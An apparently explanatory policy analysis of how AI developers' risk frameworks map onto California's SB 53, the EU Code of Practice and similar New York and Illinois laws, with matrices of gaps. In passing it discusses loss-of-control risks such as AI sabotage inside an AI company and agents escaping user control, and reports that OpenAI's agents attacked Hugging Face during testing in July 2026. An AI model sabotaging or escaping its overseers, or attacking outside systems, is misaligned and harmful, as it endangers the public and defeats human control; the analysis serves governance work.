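A mapping can have gaps even when every legal heading has a developer category next to it. Both lists can include "CBRN" even though a radiological threshold is missing. Some harms have no heading in either list, so comparing the two won't reveal them.

### Sorting risks into four groups

A reviewer can check a finished mapping in four steps:

1. **List the risks in small units.** Split CBRN by type of weapon, and split cyberattacks into those that people direct and those that nobody supervises. Add everything the developer tracks, then the wider harms that the Code gives as examples, such as discrimination.
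2. **Write down the legal source.** Copy the words in SB 53 or the Code that name the risk, or write "none". The Code's wider examples don't count as named, because a signatory must consider them but may conclude that none is systemic.
3. **Look for a working threshold.** A threshold works if a test or an observation can show that a model has reached it, if it doesn't assume more harm than the law does, and if the developer has promised to act when a model reaches it.
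4. **Put the risk in a group.**

The groups are:

- **One law only:** SB 53 or the Code names the risk, but not both. The developer can leave it out of one assessment if it gives the reason.
- **No working threshold:** At least one law names the risk, but the developer couldn't tell when a model had become dangerous.
- **Developer only:** The developer tracks a risk that neither law names.
- **Neither:** No law names the risk and the developer doesn't track it.

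A risk passes the check if both laws name it and the developer has a working threshold for it. Harmful manipulation at OpenAI fits two groups, since only the Code names it and OpenAI has no tiers for it. A reviewer should file such a risk under "no working threshold", because that is the gap the developer has to fix.

### METR's model framework under the same check

The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is based mainly on the Code. It has a key that shows which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. A company that marked its own framework this way would have finished step 2 in advance, and could quickly find the affected passages whenever a law changed.

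The August 2025 version contains draft risk tiers, and the check finds a gap under every heading:

| The Code's risk | METR's draft tier | What the tier leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model can carry out damaging attacks by itself at no more than the cost of human experts | Attacks that people direct with a model's help |
| CBRN | The model's guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that kill more than 100 people | Radiological and nuclear weapons; smaller attacks; help for experts |
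| Loss of control | One tier for automated AI research, another for sabotage inside the AI company | An agent that escapes its user's control |
| Harmful manipulation | Blank | Everything |

Some of these tiers are unusually easy to measure. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the research tier if it completes machine-learning projects of at least that length half the time, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed.

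The cyber tier matches SB 53's clause on unsupervised attacks better than it matches the Code, though METR points companies to material for adding tiers based on help to human attackers. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, without considering the injuries and property damage that SB 53 also counts. METR wrote this version before Newsom signed SB 53.

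METR doesn't recommend the draft as a finished policy. It warns that the safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers, and it doesn't consider the November version state of the art. The gaps still show that a company can copy all four of the Code's headings and definitions without having thresholds that cover them.

### The matrix for four developers

This matrix shows the check applied to the developers' public documents. For Anthropic, "announced list" means the risks in its December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework.

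| Risk | Named by | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Both | Tiers 2 and 3 | CB-1 and CB-2 | Tracked and critical levels | CB 1 to CB 3 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Both | Category without a threshold | Tiers in the compliance framework | Category with unlisted scenarios | No listed outcome |
| Cyberattacks that people direct | Code | Tiers 2 and 3 | Compliance framework | Critical level for severe harm | Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 |
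| Cyberattacks without supervision | SB 53; Code if large and sophisticated | Tiers 2 and 3; weak targets unclear | Compliance framework | Critical level for misuse | Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft without supervision | SB 53 | Under loss of control; poor fit | Not in the announced list | No clear place | Scams and extortion; violence provisional |
| Loss of control | Both | Exploratory tiers | Tiers in the compliance framework | Tracked level | Two outcomes; containment unfinished |
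| Harmful manipulation | Code | Category without tiers | Not in the announced list | Exploratory level | No listed outcome |
| Automated AI research | Neither, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | Not in the announced list | Two critical levels | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination, psychological harm, concentration of power | Neither; examples in the Code | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

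Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk for which all four companies have published a threshold, and even those thresholds may not match the law's harm levels. Crimes that a model commits without human supervision are the least well covered risk on SB 53's list. None of the four companies has a threshold that clearly covers all of these crimes, though Meta comes closest with its outcome for scams and extortion.

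A reviewer also shouldn't compare companies by counting filled cells in the matrix. OpenAI has an entry for every risk that either law names, more than Anthropic or Meta, but several of its entries are exploratory or have no threshold. A "none listed" entry may also be less serious than it looks, because companies handle some of these harms under other policies. Meta, for example, says it uses other safety processes for gradual harms. In such cases, the reviewer should ask for the other policy and check whether it contains a risk assessment or only a rule for users.

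### Harms that fit no category

**Discrimination and other fundamental rights.** Weak models can also give biased replies, but few employers would let one run their whole hiring process. If a thousand employers hand hiring to the same advanced model, one bias could shut the same applicants out of jobs at all of them, and this could happen only because the model was good enough to do the whole job. A signatory could reasonably call that risk systemic and assess it through the Code's open route.

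**Psychological harm.** The Code gives harm to public mental health as an example. SB 53 doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages lonely users to harm themselves, because that harm isn't on its list and affects people one at a time. California deals with part of the problem in a separate statute, Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks before release, prepare a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and by default limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

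Adam's Law binds whoever offers the chatbot, which may not be the company that trained the model. It exempts many workplace, educational and customer-service chatbots, and most of its provisions protect only children. If a frontier developer's mapping only cites Adam's Law, the harm to adults remains unassessed.

**Financial loss without property damage.** If many investment firms ran trading agents built on one model, the agents might all sell the same shares at once. If those shares lost $50 billion in value, none of that loss would count under SB 53, which excludes lost equity value. The Act's phrase "a significant impact on the Union market" fits this event well. METR includes economic security among the risks its hypothetical company reviews.

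**Concentration of power.** A small group could use AI agents to do the work of thousands of officials or soldiers, some of whom would have refused an illegal order. This could happen without injury or property loss, so SB 53 doesn't apply. The Code gives this risk as an example, but self-assessment is especially awkward here because the developer may be the one gaining power. It would be sensible for an outsider to examine who inside the company can give the model instructions that others can't see.

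SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a federal agency lawfully uses a model to select military targets and an error kills 60 civilians, those deaths fall outside the definition. The exclusion covers only the government's activity, so the developer of a model the government buys still has to assess what would happen if someone stole the model from the developer's servers. A good mapping would list the uses the company has excluded and explain why it believes they are lawful.

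### 200 deaths in 200 events

Over one year, 200 people ask a model about their medicines, follow confident but wrong advice about doses, and die. The deaths happen in different towns on different days.

Each of these events kills one person, far below SB 53's threshold for a single incident. The statute's wording favors treating them as separate incidents, because it describes an incident "involving a frontier model doing" something on its list, and the model gave its advice in 200 separate conversations. A lawyer could still argue that the incident was the developer's release of one faulty model.

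Even if a court added the deaths together, giving bad medical advice isn't on the list. Two variations separate the problems:

| Version | More than 50 casualties in one incident? | Listed act? | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people follow wrong advice about medicines | No | No | Not covered |
| 200 poisoners get expert help with a toxic agent, and each kills one person | No | Yes, if the agent counts as a chemical weapon | Not covered |
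| One unsupervised agent attacks a network of medical devices in a night and kills 200 patients | Yes | Yes, a cyberattack | Covered, if the risk was foreseeable and material |

The poisoners are the more troubling omission. A developer could have a perfect chemical-weapons category and still correctly report no catastrophic risk after its model helped 200 poisoners commit murder. The model would probably still reach the developer's chemical threshold, since thresholds are based on capability, but this protection is a by-product of how developers design their tests.

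Under the Code, the medical case could be a risk to public health, and the harm could spread through every health app built on the model. It is again doubtful whether the risk meets the requirement of being specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models also give bad advice. A signatory might answer that people trust an advanced model enough to skip seeing a doctor, but it would need evidence for that.

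The Code's incident rules could also reveal the deaths, because a signatory must report even a single death linked to its model and consider such incidents when it next looks for systemic risks. After 50 such reports, a company would struggle to explain why it hadn't considered medical advice as a possible systemic risk. SB 53 wouldn't require reports of these deaths, because wrong advice is neither a loss of control nor any other kind of reportable incident.

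Tests before release probably wouldn't find the danger. If people had a billion conversations about health with the model in that year, one in five million would have ended in a death. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 0.2% chance of including such a conversation. The developer might also reply that the model's good advice saved more than 200 lives. That matters for deciding whether to accept the risk, but the developer would have to assess the risk first.

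### Looking for a fifth systemic risk

The public documents don't show whether a signatory has identified a systemic risk beyond the four specified in the Code. A signatory would record such a finding in its Model Report, which the public doesn't see in full. The four categories in OpenAI's public summary match the specified risks. Google's separate category for automated AI research is the closest public example of a fifth, but Google doesn't present it as a systemic risk under the Code.

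An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company searched and found nothing or found a fifth risk and told only the AI Office. METR's August draft has a simple remedy. Its hypothetical company lists in its model cards the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. A real signatory could publish the same information without revealing anything dangerous.

There is evidence that developers' frameworks were weak at this kind of search before the compliance documents of 2026. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they gave a score on every criterion, along with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

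Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
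| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence and described no process for noticing new dangers. In the four-group check, the "neither" group will therefore usually look empty in a company's own mapping, since nobody has looked for risks that belong in it.

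All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. This is harder to fix than weak governance, because a company with poor governance can copy a competitor, but even the best practices of all 12 companies combined scored only 28% on risk analysis.

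These scores measure distance from one demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the paper that supplied their benchmark. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company that searches for new risks every week could score zero if it never wrote this down. Written commitments still matter most for a legal mapping, because regulators can hold a company only to what it has written.

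### For and against narrow definitions

The strongest argument for a narrow definition is that it makes companies do a few things properly. A team can test whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but it is much less clear how to test for "risk to society as a whole". A developer that had to assess every social effect of its models might produce a long document with few useful measurements. Separate laws can cover discrimination, consumer deception and chatbots for children. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, points out that most state AI laws and proposals already focus on bias, discrimination or deception, and that New York's law on frontier models is unusual in focusing on catastrophic risk.

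Supporters can also argue that a broad bill leads to no assessments if it never becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Critics see the same history as a loss. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The separate laws on other harms mostly regulate businesses that use a model or offer a chatbot. They rarely require the model's developer to examine it, though the developer knows the model best and can fix a fault for every user at once.

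The narrower definition is still hard to apply, because SB 53 has no test for "material", "incident" or "meaningful human oversight". Soon after Newsom signed the law, an article in Lawfare argued that state officials should clarify the ambiguous terms in California's new AI laws early, because companies would otherwise face years of uncertainty while enforcement actions and lawsuits settled what the terms mean.

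The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. Measurability is a good reason to limit which risks require thresholds and carry penalties. But a company can search incident reports for other risks and record which harms it rejected without having a test for any of them, so the search need not be limited to measurable risks. The Code separates the two duties by fixing four risks and requiring a broader search. California's law does not require the search, so the 200 medical deaths could occur without obliging a developer there to notice them.

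### New York, Illinois and the next changes in California

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, used a different test, "critical harm" of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). When Governor Hochul signed it, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

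New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's casualty threshold, "single incident" requirement, closed list of acts and all three exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the definitions match so closely, a developer can use one mapping for all three states, but any gap in California's definition also appears in the other two. For example, none of the three covers the 200 deaths from wrong medical advice.

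The states differ in what they do with the mapping:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not compared here |
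| Official review that could reach the definition of catastrophic risk | No | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The Illinois entries follow the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act. Its audit requirement could matter most for mapping. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and must say whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which requires the company to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A careful auditor would notice if a company had no threshold for theft by an unsupervised model. The audit wouldn't cover discrimination or concentration of power, because the Illinois definition excludes them.

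New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so it could become the first regulator to clarify terms such as "incident". From 2028, the office that administers the act must also report every year and recommend any changes to the law. California's yearly review is much narrower. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can suggest covering more companies, but it doesn't review the definition of catastrophic risk. It stopped taking comments on 1 June 2026. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change such definitions directly, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the final law leaves every change to the legislature.

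Pressure to change the law increased after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), the state published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. The recommendations don't change any company's mapping yet, but binding standards would give companies less freedom to choose their own thresholds.

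Two days before the recommendations came out, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office also alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI has described the attack as a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards.

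A careful mapping would have placed the attack below SB 53's harm threshold, but the state sued on grounds that don't depend on the number of casualties. A developer can properly use its mapping to decide which risks to report under SB 53, but if it also uses the mapping to decide which risks to control, it could be sued over an incident that the mapping correctly excluded.
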